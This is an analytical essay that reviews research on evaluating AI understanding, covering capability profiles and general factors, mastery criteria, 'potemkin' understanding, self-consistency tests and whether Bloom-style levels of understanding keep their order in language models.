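*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its domains in advance, so that a developer can't pass by picking the ones its model is good at. But it objects that the definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. The choice of domains is also debatable. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from the human classification, such as smell and touch. They kept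 working memory and speed, which Zhou and colleagues rejected because they reveal little about AI systems. For example, a computer can add faster than any person without understanding arithmetic any better.

### One factor across many models

The case for a single number is stronger than these examples suggest. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, one number might be nearly as good as a profile.

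Researchers look for such factors by working out how few underlying quantities could explain the differences between many models' scores on many benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues describe two early attempts. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found only one. Zhou and colleagues think the teams probably disagreed because they studied different models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also gives each model a single score in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

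One factor can account for all the differences between models while every one of the models is badly uneven. Here are four invented models, with scores in per cent:

| Model | Exam questions | Noticing a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 5 |
| Q | 50 | 10 |
| R | 70 | 15 |
| S | 90 | 20 |

The two columns correlate perfectly, so one number for each model ranks the models correctly and is enough to work out both scores. But the best model passes the exam and still misses four out of five false premises. A person who scored 90% on the exam would probably do much better, and someone who saw only the single number would have no warning of the model's weakness.

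Factor analysis misses a weakness that all models share equally, because it uses only the differences between models. Shared weaknesses are quite likely because developers train their models on similar text by similar methods.

A model's results can be uneven even when tests correlate strongly with the general factor. If two tests each correlate at 0.9 with that factor and have nothing else in common, a model's standing on one will still typically differ from its standing on the other by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The factor will also look stronger when the models tested vary widely in ability. The 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested range from Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to o1, which got 84%. In a sample that wide, the same models will come top and bottom on nearly every test. The factor is less useful for choosing between the best two models.

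Human intelligence theory also accepts both a general factor and separate abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as having a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists still report separate scores for verbal and spatial ability because they help explain why someone can write well but navigate poorly.

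### How often a system must succeed

Even with one model and one kind of task, the level assigned depends on the mastery criterion. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of task they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes when the criterion was success half the time, and 27 minutes when it was success 80% of the time. The first figure is nearly 11 times the second. The Newfoundland researchers had the same problem with the van Hiele test.

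METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to success rate against the logarithm of task length. As a rough extrapolation, a curve through those two points would put success at 90% for tasks of only about 7 minutes.

The criterion can also change which of two models ranks higher. A second model that managed 3 hours at 50% and 35 minutes at 80% would be behind Claude on the first measure and ahead on the second, because its success would fall more steeply as tasks got longer. The ability scores in a profile also leave out this steepness. Two models may both have an ability of 4 in logic, but if one has a steep curve and the other a shallow one, the first might get 98% of Level 2 questions right and the second only 73%. So a profile should give the slope of each curve as well as the point where it crosses 50%.

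The right criterion depends on the consequences of a failure. A programmer who can test each result in a minute may be happy with a system that works half the time, but an 80% success rate is poor for a system that pays invoices without supervision.

### Whether the scales bring human levels back in

People wrote the 18 scales, and Zhou and colleagues based the levels for knowledge roughly on elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. To keep the other scales consistent, they used a rule of thumb based on how many people one would have to ask to be 95% sure that at least one would answer a question correctly. That number is about 1,000 at Level 3 and 10,000 at Level 4. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound on error rates, about 3 in 1,000 people could answer a Level 3 question, and about 3 in 10,000 could answer a Level 4 question.

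The researchers estimated the levels rather than testing thousands of people, and at least one of their examples doesn't fit. They suggest that the Sally-Anne task, a false-belief test like the one about the boy's chocolate, may be at Level 4 for modelling other minds, but most five-year-olds pass it. If that task and a logic problem that nearly everyone fails are both at Level 4, a model with an ability of 4 on both scales isn't equally good at modelling other minds and at logic in any useful sense.

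Scales based on human difficulty can still work for machines, and this can be tested. If what makes a question hard for people made no difference to models, the ratings wouldn't predict failure. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues looked at the questions where its demand was at least as high as that of any other scale. On every scale except spatial reasoning, models succeeded less often as the demand rose. This supports a weak form of cumulative order within those scales, in which models usually do worse as demands rise. It doesn't show that a model that can answer a hard question can answer a particular easy one.

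The way Zhou and colleagues calculate abilities makes exceptions hard to see. They fit a curve that cannot rise as the level increases, so if a model did badly on Level 2 questions and well on Level 4 questions, the curve would be flat instead of showing the dip. They also add an imaginary point at Level 20, where they assume that every model fails, and give it as much weight as all the real levels together. This is a reasonable way to constrain the curve, but it means that the abilities above 5 that some models receive depend partly on an assumed result.

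Burnell and colleagues instead let the models' results determine the dimensions. Those dimensions depend less on human ideas about ability, but they can change whenever someone adds new models, and a person still has to interpret each one. Human scales stay the same and are easier to understand, but they cover only the difficulties that people thought of. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model can answer two similar wordings of a question differently, although both wordings would normally get the same ratings. A profile would then predict the same result for both wordings and be wrong about one of them.

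## Whether AI systems misunderstand in the ways people do

Teachers trust short exams, although an exam covers only a tiny part of its subject. A teacher can usually find out whether a pupil knows what a haiku is by asking about three or four poems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why short exams work for people and argue that they may not work for language models. Pupils who misunderstand haiku do so in a few familiar ways, so a few well-chosen questions can detect them all. A model might misunderstand haiku in a way no teacher has seen, so it could answer those questions correctly without knowing what a haiku is.

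### What a short exam takes for granted

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that takes any relevant text, such as a poem, and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept under that interpretation and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*. The human set, F_h, contains every interpretation people might actually have, including f\* and the usual misreadings. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, and someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

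A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation would answer correctly throughout:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose people misunderstand "haiku" in only three ways. The table shows which of three poems each reader, and a hypothetical machine, would call a haiku.

| Reader's idea of a haiku | 5-8-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about a motorway | 5-7-5, about a frog, ends in a question |
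|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Yes | No | No |
| Any three short lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5-7-5, but only about nature | No | No | Yes |
| The machine's | No | Yes | No |

The first two poems are a keystone set because anyone who misunderstands haiku in one of the ways people do will misjudge at least one of them. The machine judges both correctly but rejects the third because it doesn't accept haiku that end in a question. This error is a potemkin, an error on a concept by a system that answered the keystone set correctly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

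If F_l is the set of interpretations that language models might have, a keystone set is a valid test for models when F_l = F_h. That condition is stricter than necessary. The test would still work if models had misreadings of their own, as long as each misreading led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. For example, an examiner who knew about the machine in the table could add the third poem to the test.

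Even an exam that doesn't detect potemkins can show how well a model will do on more questions of the same kind. But the model may not be able to do everything else we expect from a person with the same score.

In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it used words that didn't rhyme. It seemed to recognise this when asked about the result. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

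### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. As the keystone for each concept, they asked the model only to define it. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often models made mistakes when using concepts they had defined correctly.

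| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing", but they didn't double the other two. Classification therefore has the highest potemkin rate in the table even though it has the lowest share of wrong answers.

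Error rates also differed widely between subjects. Averaged over the seven models, 71% of the generated examples were wrong in game theory and only 16% in psychological biases. Some of the game theory tasks would be hard for people too. One task is to write a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number is different and exactly four outcomes, for example, are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A student who understood Pareto optimality well could still get this wrong at the first attempt.

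In classification, the models did worst on the biases, getting about 35% of answers wrong. They had to classify whether the writer of a post on the Reddit forum r/AmIOverreacting showed a particular bias, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Psychologists can reasonably disagree about whether someone is catastrophising, so some of the models' errors may be defensible. The game theory questions have definite answers, and the models got about 21% of those wrong, which is still a lot for systems that had just defined the concepts correctly.

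### Would people do better?

Nobody gave people the tasks the models were given, so their error rates can't be compared. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. People can also get the chosen questions right without understanding the subject, as Benny did when he passed his school's tests using faulty rules.

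This is a good objection to using a definition as the keystone, but not to the framework itself. If some people can define a haiku but not recognise one, the definition is not a keystone. A model that does the same may be misunderstanding as people do, like a pupil who has memorised the definition. The post's author guesses that people would still make fewer errors than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they selected those examples, so we can't infer from them how common such mistakes are.

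They also simulated a larger keystone, which required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. A model that passed counted as understanding the concept if it got ten further examples right. Adding questions to the keystone improved the results only modestly. However, a person who gets each question right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting all ten right (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so the simulation can't easily separate models that misunderstand a concept from models that understand it but make occasional errors.

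The formal definition has the same difficulty. It assumes each model has one fixed interpretation of a concept, and a single wrong answer makes that interpretation differ from f\*. By that standard, a poetry teacher who miscounts the syllables of one haiku in a thousand doesn't understand haiku. Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so one wrong answer may not reflect a lasting interpretation.

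### Contradicting oneself

A second test measures whether a model sticks to one interpretation of a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate request, they asked each model whether each of its own answers was an example of the concept. They called the share of mismatches incoherence and again doubled it, so that 1 means no better than guessing.

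The average score was 0.22, meaning that models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases, which is hard to explain by any single wrong idea about a concept. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in only 1.5%. But a model can have a low score and still be wrong about a concept. Someone who believes that haiku have 5-8-5 syllables would write incorrect haiku, judge them correct and get a perfect score.

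*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the test to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples and 0.67 at recognising their own invalid ones. With equal numbers of valid and invalid examples, these scores would give an incoherence of 0.22, the same as the earlier average, although the concepts and most of the models had changed. GPT-5 did much better, scoring 0.96 on valid examples and 0.91 on invalid ones.

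They also found that more consistent models repeated more of a set of medical errors that doctors had confirmed, even after accounting for the models' performance on ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few to make this a general rule, but the result fits the 5-8-5 reader. It suggests that when a system checks its own medical advice and gives the same answer, it may only be repeating its mistake.

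### Is the automated rate a lower bound?

Mancoridis and colleagues also wanted a test that needs no human graders. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and continue only if it answers correctly.
2. Have it write five more questions about the same concept and answer them.
3. Have it rewrite each answer to include a subtle error.
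4. In a new request, have it grade an answer, and count a potemkin if it rejects the original or accepts the altered version.

The models gave the unexpected grade 31% of the time, which becomes a potemkin rate of 0.62 after doubling. The researchers describe this as a lower bound. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and either error shows misunderstanding. The procedure also misses cases where the model accepts its own wrong answer, so the true rate should be higher.

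In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but disagreed with this answer when it had to grade it.

But a wrong grade needn't come from misunderstanding the concept. Under the grading prompt, the model should accept an answer only if it is completely correct, including the reasoning, so it might reject a right answer because of a clumsy explanation. The altered answers are a bigger problem. If the model tries to add an error and fails, the altered answer is still correct, and the procedure counts a potemkin when the grader rightly accepts it. Even when the error is real, the model might miss it without misunderstanding the concept, as teachers sometimes overlook a subtle error in good work on a subject they understand.

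The results give a reason for doubt, because o3-mini had the lowest incoherence of any model, yet its grades were wrong 33% of the time in the automated test. The two tests used different concepts, which may explain part of the gap. It seems more likely that the automated test also measures how well a model can plant and find errors.

The figure of 0.62 could be too high as well as too low, so it isn't a true lower bound. Even if the argument were sound, it would support a bound of 31%, because 0.62 is the same result on a doubled scale. The figure doesn't mean that the models misunderstood 62% of the questions.

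### Newer models

All the models in the 2025 study are now old, but researchers have run similar tests on later ones. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, used 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers added five tasks for each rule:

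- write a program that carries it out;
- say which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- invent a new pair;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models solved between 63% and 89% of the original puzzles, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. Much of this drop is expected, because a model with a 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59% of the time if the tasks were independent. The researchers also mostly used low reasoning settings. Switching off Claude's reasoning reduced its share of complete passes from 38% to 22%, so more reasoning might have increased it.

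Based on the counts that Beger and colleagues give, models that had written a correct program for the rule then misjudged 7% of the pairs, got 16% of their invented pairs wrong and failed 10% of the backwards tasks. GPT-5.4 misjudged only about 3% of the pairs. These cases are a closer parallel to the earlier study, and their error rates are well below the 27.5% and 40% reported in 2025. However, the tasks are different, and a working program is stronger evidence that a model has grasped a rule than a definition in words is.

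Beger and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its program agreed with its wrong answer only 21% of the time. They take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so the 21% figure adds little information beyond the error rates.

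The researchers also made 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training. After writing an apparently correct program, the models misjudged 19% of the pairs and got 40% of the pairs they invented wrong. This looks like a return to the 2025 results, but a program counted as correct if it worked on the puzzle's own few grids, and about half of these programs failed on additional grids. In those cases the model had probably found the wrong rule, as a person might, and its later errors weren't potemkins.

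Another of their experiments helps separate slips from misunderstandings. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given the same task five times. If GPT-5.4 understood a rule in one use but not in another, varying the tasks should have exposed failures much more often than repeating one. Most of these failures look more like slips, which an evaluator can find just by repeating a question.

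Some tests find no gap between having a rule and using it. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested 16 models that can read images, and all but one applied a rule almost perfectly once they were told it. Ten of them did badly at inferring the rule from examples, even when the examples were in words. At the other extreme, *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on games in which competing sellers choose where to set up. It described the right strategy about 30% of the time but hardly ever carried it out. GPT-5-mini carried it out more often.

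### Human mistakes and machine mistakes

To tell whether a model misunderstands in an unusual way, one has to look at which mistakes it makes, since a high error rate doesn't show this. PotARCin has some evidence. Some of the wrong pairs that models had to judge came from people's failed attempts to solve the puzzles. Programs made the others, for example by recolouring part of a grid.

On the original puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude accepted the human mistakes more often than other wrong answers. Claude accepted 21% of them, compared with 9% of the recoloured grids. MiniMax M2.5, the weakest of the five models on the extra tasks, accepted 31% of the human mistakes and 40% of the recoloured grids. Perhaps the stronger models misread these puzzles in somewhat human ways. But people's mistakes tend to be close to the right answer, which would make them harder for anybody to spot, and the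 researchers didn't ask people to judge the same pairs.

Models' concepts differ from people's in at least one respect. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People often mention feelings or experiences, while the models gave more words that just go together with the original word. The researchers sorted the replies into categories and compared how often each one came up for each word. These frequencies would correlate at above 0.9 between two groups of people, but at no more than 0.37 between any model and people.

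The models had more information about people's associations than their own associations showed. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate how strongly words related to emotion, colour and so on, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. In any case, an unusual association isn't an error, since someone who thinks of "law" before "fairness" when they hear "justice" may still use the word correctly.

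The models were also much more like one another than like people. If the same is true of their errors, evaluators could collect the mistakes that models typically make and write questions to detect them, as Brown and Burton did for children's subtraction. These questions would form a keystone set for machines, which would need regular revision because a new model may have faults that no earlier model had.

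### Knowing something in only one form

Potemkins would be less surprising if a model stored its definition of a concept separately from the knowledge it uses to apply it. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) gives some reason to think this can happen. It defines compartmentalisation as a model's failure to connect different presentations of the same thing, such as a fact stated in English and in Swahili. In the worst case, the model learns the fact separately in each language.

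They tested this with artificial languages made from ordinary English text. They gave every token several code numbers, one for each "language", so that the languages had exactly the same content and grammar but no tokens in common, and then trained small models on the mixture. With eight languages, one model needed five times as many training steps to predict text as well as a model trained on a single language. The problem persisted in models with nearly a billion weights.

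A model could have avoided this slowdown. When Howe and Wingate started training with matching internal values for each word in every language, the model learned as fast as it would have with one language, but ordinary training didn't produce those matching values.

The paper's most relevant result for potemkins is about translation. Models trained with added passages that appeared first in one language and then in another soon learned to translate almost perfectly. Yet for most of the numbers of languages tested, this hardly helped them apply what they had learned in one language to another. Being able to translate did not usually make them treat the two versions as the same knowledge.

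Something similar happens with real text. Howe and Wingate cite Calderon and colleagues, who found that leading models can correctly complete many facts in a Wikipedia-style passage but can't give the same facts when asked for them. They also mention the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A.

Definitions of ABAB rhyme appear in textbooks and the rhymes themselves in poems, so a model may learn the two separately. Howe and Wingate didn't study potemkins, and their models were small, so this is only a possible cause. Separate learning would also explain why some failures go away when a model reasons before answering, because it can write out the definition and then refer to it. The evidence that reasoning helps is mixed. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3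 and classified examples slightly better, but it got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, compared with 36% for V3.

### What people expect after one good answer

Most people who use a model don't have a keystone set, but see it do something impressive and guess what else it can do. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa, who worked on the potemkin study, says that when something talks and writes proofs like a person, it is natural to assume it has a mental model of the world like a person's.

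In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people how a person or a model had done on one question and asked whether that person or model would get another one right. People's guesses followed predictable patterns, but models often didn't perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

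A model that is better at everything can still leave its users with more wrong answers, because they may trust it with harder questions. Suppose a weak model makes so many obvious mistakes that people trust it only with spelling, where it is right 99% of the time. A stronger model is right 99.5% of the time on spelling and 85% of the time on tax questions, and it does so well in conversation that people start asking it about their taxes. They get wrong answers to 15% of those questions, compared with 1% of the spelling questions they asked the weak model.

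People also expect a system that can do hard things to manage easy ones. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They gave several generations of models tasks such as addition and anagrams, graded by how hard people find them. Like people, the models failed more often on harder questions. But even the best models made some mistakes on easy questions, so users could not safely stop checking answers even on those. Later models were also less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a wrong answer, which people checking the answers often missed.

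Those models are several generations old, and current ones rarely fail at simple addition, but more recent models can still get easy questions wrong. In Golsefid's test, o4-mini usually overlooked impossible premises. Someone who had watched it solve school word problems would have had little reason to expect this.

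## Whether levels of understanding keep their order in AI systems

Under a levelled model of understanding, someone who has reached a higher level in a subject has also reached the lower ones. For example, someone who can predict how a change to a recipe would affect the cake can also follow the recipe. Because this applies to one subject at a time, an AI system can prove a theorem and then get an easy question about something else wrong without contradicting the model. The assumption of cumulative order holds fairly well for people learning geometry, but language models don't learn in the order that schools teach.

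### Five levels for an algorithm

Algorithms are a good test of the assumption because nobody disputes what an algorithm does at each step. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2024) proposed five levels of understanding an algorithm, based on Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as a representation that one can manipulate. They put similar questions to students and to three OpenAI models.

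One of their two examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. You divide the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. The last number you divided by is the GCD. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the GCD is 3.

| Level | What it takes | Example |
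|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get simple cases right | Compute GCD(24, 15) |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show the steps as well | Compute GCD(462, 948), showing each step |
| 3. Representation | Give instructions that work for any input | Write a function that computes the GCD of two integers |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Find an input with a given property, or explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Find the x below 55 for which GCD(55, x) takes the most steps, or explain the algorithm to a student who struggles with remainders |
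| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Work out the effect of changing the input or the algorithm | Decide whether GCD(2x, y) always takes more divisions than GCD(x, y) when x is greater than y, or explain why neighbouring Fibonacci numbers take the most steps |

The answer to the first Level 4 question is 34. The remainders are 21, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the algorithm takes eight divisions, compared with three for x = 33. Both 55 and 34 belong to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. In every division except the last, the smaller number goes into the larger only once, so the numbers shrink as slowly as possible. Someone who sees this can go straight to 34. But a program could also find it by running the algorithm on all 54 candidates, which requires only Level 1 ability, so Reid and Vempala also ask how the number was chosen.

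The Level 5 claim about GCD(2x, y) is false. With x = 3 and y = 2, GCD(x, y) takes two divisions and GCD(2x, y) takes one.

Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could reach the first three levels, which they class as shallow learning. They intend each level to be harder than the one before, but their definitions include only part of that order. A system must pass Levels 1 and 2 to pass Level 3, but the definitions of Levels 4 and 5 don't require passing any lower level. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether a system can pass Level 5 and fail Level 2.

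### Students and GPT models

The researchers recruited 34 students from algorithms courses. They excluded those who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who answered fewer than half the questions, leaving 10 doctoral students and 13 undergraduates. Each student answered one question per level about either Euclid's algorithm or the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the most that can flow through a network, such as a set of pipes. Ford–Fulkerson looks for a route with spare capacity from the source to the destination, called an augmenting path, and sends as much along it as will fit. It repeats this until no such route is left.

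GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each took 30 randomised versions of the test for each algorithm. The researchers marked the answers by hand from 0 to 2, giving explanations credit for being correct, suiting the audience and conveying intuition.

The students' average scores, taken over both algorithms, fell at every level. Doctoral students did better than undergraduates at Levels 4 and 5, and the differences at the lower levels were not statistically significant. GPT-4 came close to the doctoral students overall but was clearly behind them at Level 5. These are the average scores for Ford–Fulkerson:

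| Question | Undergraduates | Doctoral students | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very easy case | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 2. Harder case | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| 3. Code | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| 4. Mathematical | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 4. Verbal | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| 5. Mathematical | 0.00 | 1.40 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 5. Verbal | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.77 | 1.73 |

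GPT-4o wrote perfect code but lost about a third of the marks when it had to carry out the algorithm itself. On average, GPT-4 did better on verbal Level 5 questions than at Level 2. An evaluator who saw only those Level 5 answers and credited GPT-4 with every lower level would have been wrong about its ability to run the algorithm. Reid and Vempala suggest that the models do well at code because their training data contains plenty of code for common algorithms.

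The students don't follow the order neatly either. Doctoral students scored higher on the mathematical Level 4 question than on code, and higher on the verbal Level 5 question than on the verbal Level 4 one. The 23 students were split across two algorithms and three versions of the questions, so only about four students answered each version for each algorithm, and one poor answer can change an average a lot. The steady fall in scores over all students is therefore weak evidence that each student's understanding follows the order.

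One Level 4 question asked for a network in which Ford–Fulkerson would find exactly six augmenting paths. The simplest answer is to connect the source to the destination by six separate routes. Six of nine students drew this, and the other three didn't attempt the question. None of the GPT models' networks needed six paths, and every example the researchers reviewed was too small to have more than five. The students probably didn't run the algorithm to check their answers, because anyone who knows what a path is can see that six separate routes require six augmenting paths. Reid and Vempala take this failure as a sign that the models couldn't manipulate their representation of networks to find such a shortcut.

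The models also made mistakes that no student made. At Level 5, the task was to decide whether GCD(a, b, c) equals the GCD of GCD(a, b) and GCD(b, c), which it does. GPT-3.5 claimed to disprove this with 8, 12 and 6, although both sides equal 2. GPT-4 identified its failed counterexamples but kept generating new ones, and some of its answers ended in nonsense.

Reid and Vempala don't conclude that GPT-4 understood the algorithms better than the undergraduates, because the sample was small and some students may have been tired by the later questions. All three models are now old, and a current one would probably get most of these questions right. But getting every question right is consistent with any order of levels, so its results couldn't show whether the levels are cumulative. Testing the order in a strong model requires questions that it sometimes gets wrong.

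### Why an order can seem to break

If a model answers a higher-level question correctly but fails a lower-level one, its abilities may be in a different order from a person's. But the lower-level question may also have been harder for other reasons, such as bigger numbers or more obscure facts, or someone may have put one of the questions at the wrong level.

Running an algorithm by hand, for example, takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only 74% of the time. It could therefore do worse at Level 2 than at Level 3 even if it understood the purpose of each step.

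The students answered much the same questions as the models. On Ford–Fulkerson, both groups of students did better at running the algorithm than at code, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better at code. If the questions about running the algorithm had simply been harder, the students should have found them harder too. This is the study's best evidence that the models' abilities were in a different order. However, the students saw a picture of the network while the models got a list of connections in words, which may have made the algorithm harder for the models to run.

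Several benchmarks now sort questions by Bloom's taxonomy, and most of them leave all three explanations open.

### A different format at each level

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, tested 25 models on 405 questions in each of two versions, one for China and one for the United States. They used every Bloom level except Create. If the order held, scores should have fallen steadily, but the models found Understand harder than either Apply or Analyze:

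| Level | Average score | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 89.6% | Choose one correct statement |
| Understand | 55.3% | Choose every correct statement |
| Apply | 76.2% | Solve a planning problem |
| Analyze | 81.8% | Judge whether a claim is valid |
| Evaluate | 37.9% | Supply the term for something described |

Deng and colleagues argue that planning concepts are tied to particular laws and institutions, which makes them hard for models to explain precisely. They argue that analysis is easier because models can put together a convincing answer from patterns common in planning texts.

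Question format could explain much of the gap between the Analyze and Understand scores, even if the two levels involve no difference in thinking. One of the Understand questions required the model to judge four statements. A model that judges each statement correctly 86% of the time will score 86% on questions with one claim, but only 55% (0.86^4) on questions where it must get all four right, if its errors are independent. These figures are close to the averages for Analyze and Understand, respectively. The published scores also suggest that Understand questions gave little or no partial credit, since nearly all of the scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers.

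The Evaluate level has the opposite problem, because a model can't easily guess a missing term. One question describes a city with several loosely connected centres, and the correct answer is "Multiple nuclei model". Most teachers would surely call this remembering, though Deng and colleagues regard it as a test of practical wisdom. A low score at this level therefore doesn't show that a model is bad at evaluating.

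Deng and colleagues report that the pattern remained after they adjusted for how difficult experts thought the questions were. But since each level has its own format, this adjustment can't separate the effect of the level from that of the format. The scorer also changes, from a language model for the three lower levels to a panel of experts for the upper two.

### Sorting questions that already exist

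Another approach is to label questions from existing benchmarks. *STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to assign a Bloom level to 20,374 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and tested 16 small models from the Qwen and Llama families. It reports that performance consistently peaked at the Understand level.

Their detailed results don't support that. In mathematics, all 16 models scored zero at the Understand level, although most of them got over half of the Apply questions right. The most likely explanation is that mathematics had few or no Understand questions. The other subjects can't have had many either, because every biology score at this level is a multiple of 1/36, every physics score a multiple of 1/30 and every chemistry score a multiple of 1/13. These fractions suggest about 79 Understand questions out of more than 12,000 questions. Even in biology,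 11 of the 16 models did better on Evaluate than on Understand, though Evaluate seems to have had only 18 questions.

The levels with more questions don't show a consistent order. All 16 models did better on Analyze than on Remember in biology, but worse on Analyze in mathematics. This reversal may depend more on where the questions came from than on how models think. The mathematics questions range from school word problems to olympiad problems. If GPT-4o labelled most of the school problems Apply and most of the olympiad problems Analyze, any solver would score lower on Analyze than on Apply. In biology, a question that only requires recall may be about a very obscure fact. GPT-4o was told not to confuse difficulty with level, but even correct labels would not make questions at different levels equally difficult in other respects.

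Li and colleagues also describe a model that they say knew the facts but couldn't reason from them. In a question they place at the Analyze level, the model had to identify which of the four fundamental forces can never be described by a "pure gauge theory". It argued that gravity was the only one without such a theory and answered "gravitational". The answer key gives the weak nuclear force. The model's answer follows from its argument, although Li and colleagues write that the two contradict each other. The model may have the physics wrong, but the example doesn't show that it failed to reason from facts it knew.

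Scores fell in the expected direction on BloomAPR, a software repair benchmark. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) reports that models scored 81% at the Remember level but only 43% at the Apply level, where they had to cope with minor variations. The comparison resembles a perturbation test, and we would expect such a drop if the models had memorised many of the original repairs. The drop matters to anyone who wants to use a model on new bugs. But a lower average doesn't show that whenever a model repaired an altered bug, it could also repair the original.

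### Who decides a question's level

All these results depend on the labels, so it matters whether careful people would agree on them. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.87 to 0.92 when postgraduate students reviewed a tenth of GPT-4o's labels. But the students were checking whether the label already given to a question was reasonable, which is easier than choosing a label independently. Someone who would have chosen Apply may still accept Analyze.

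Agreement between raters also depends on how many levels they have to choose from. Two raters who always choose neighbouring levels, such as Remember and Understand, would never agree when using all six. If the levels were merged into a lower three and an upper three, the raters would disagree only when one chose Apply and the other Analyze. That is one of five neighbouring pairs, so if the pairs were equally common, they would agree 80% of the time. The merged labels could be used to test whether the upper group is harder than the lower one, but not whether Understand comes before Apply.

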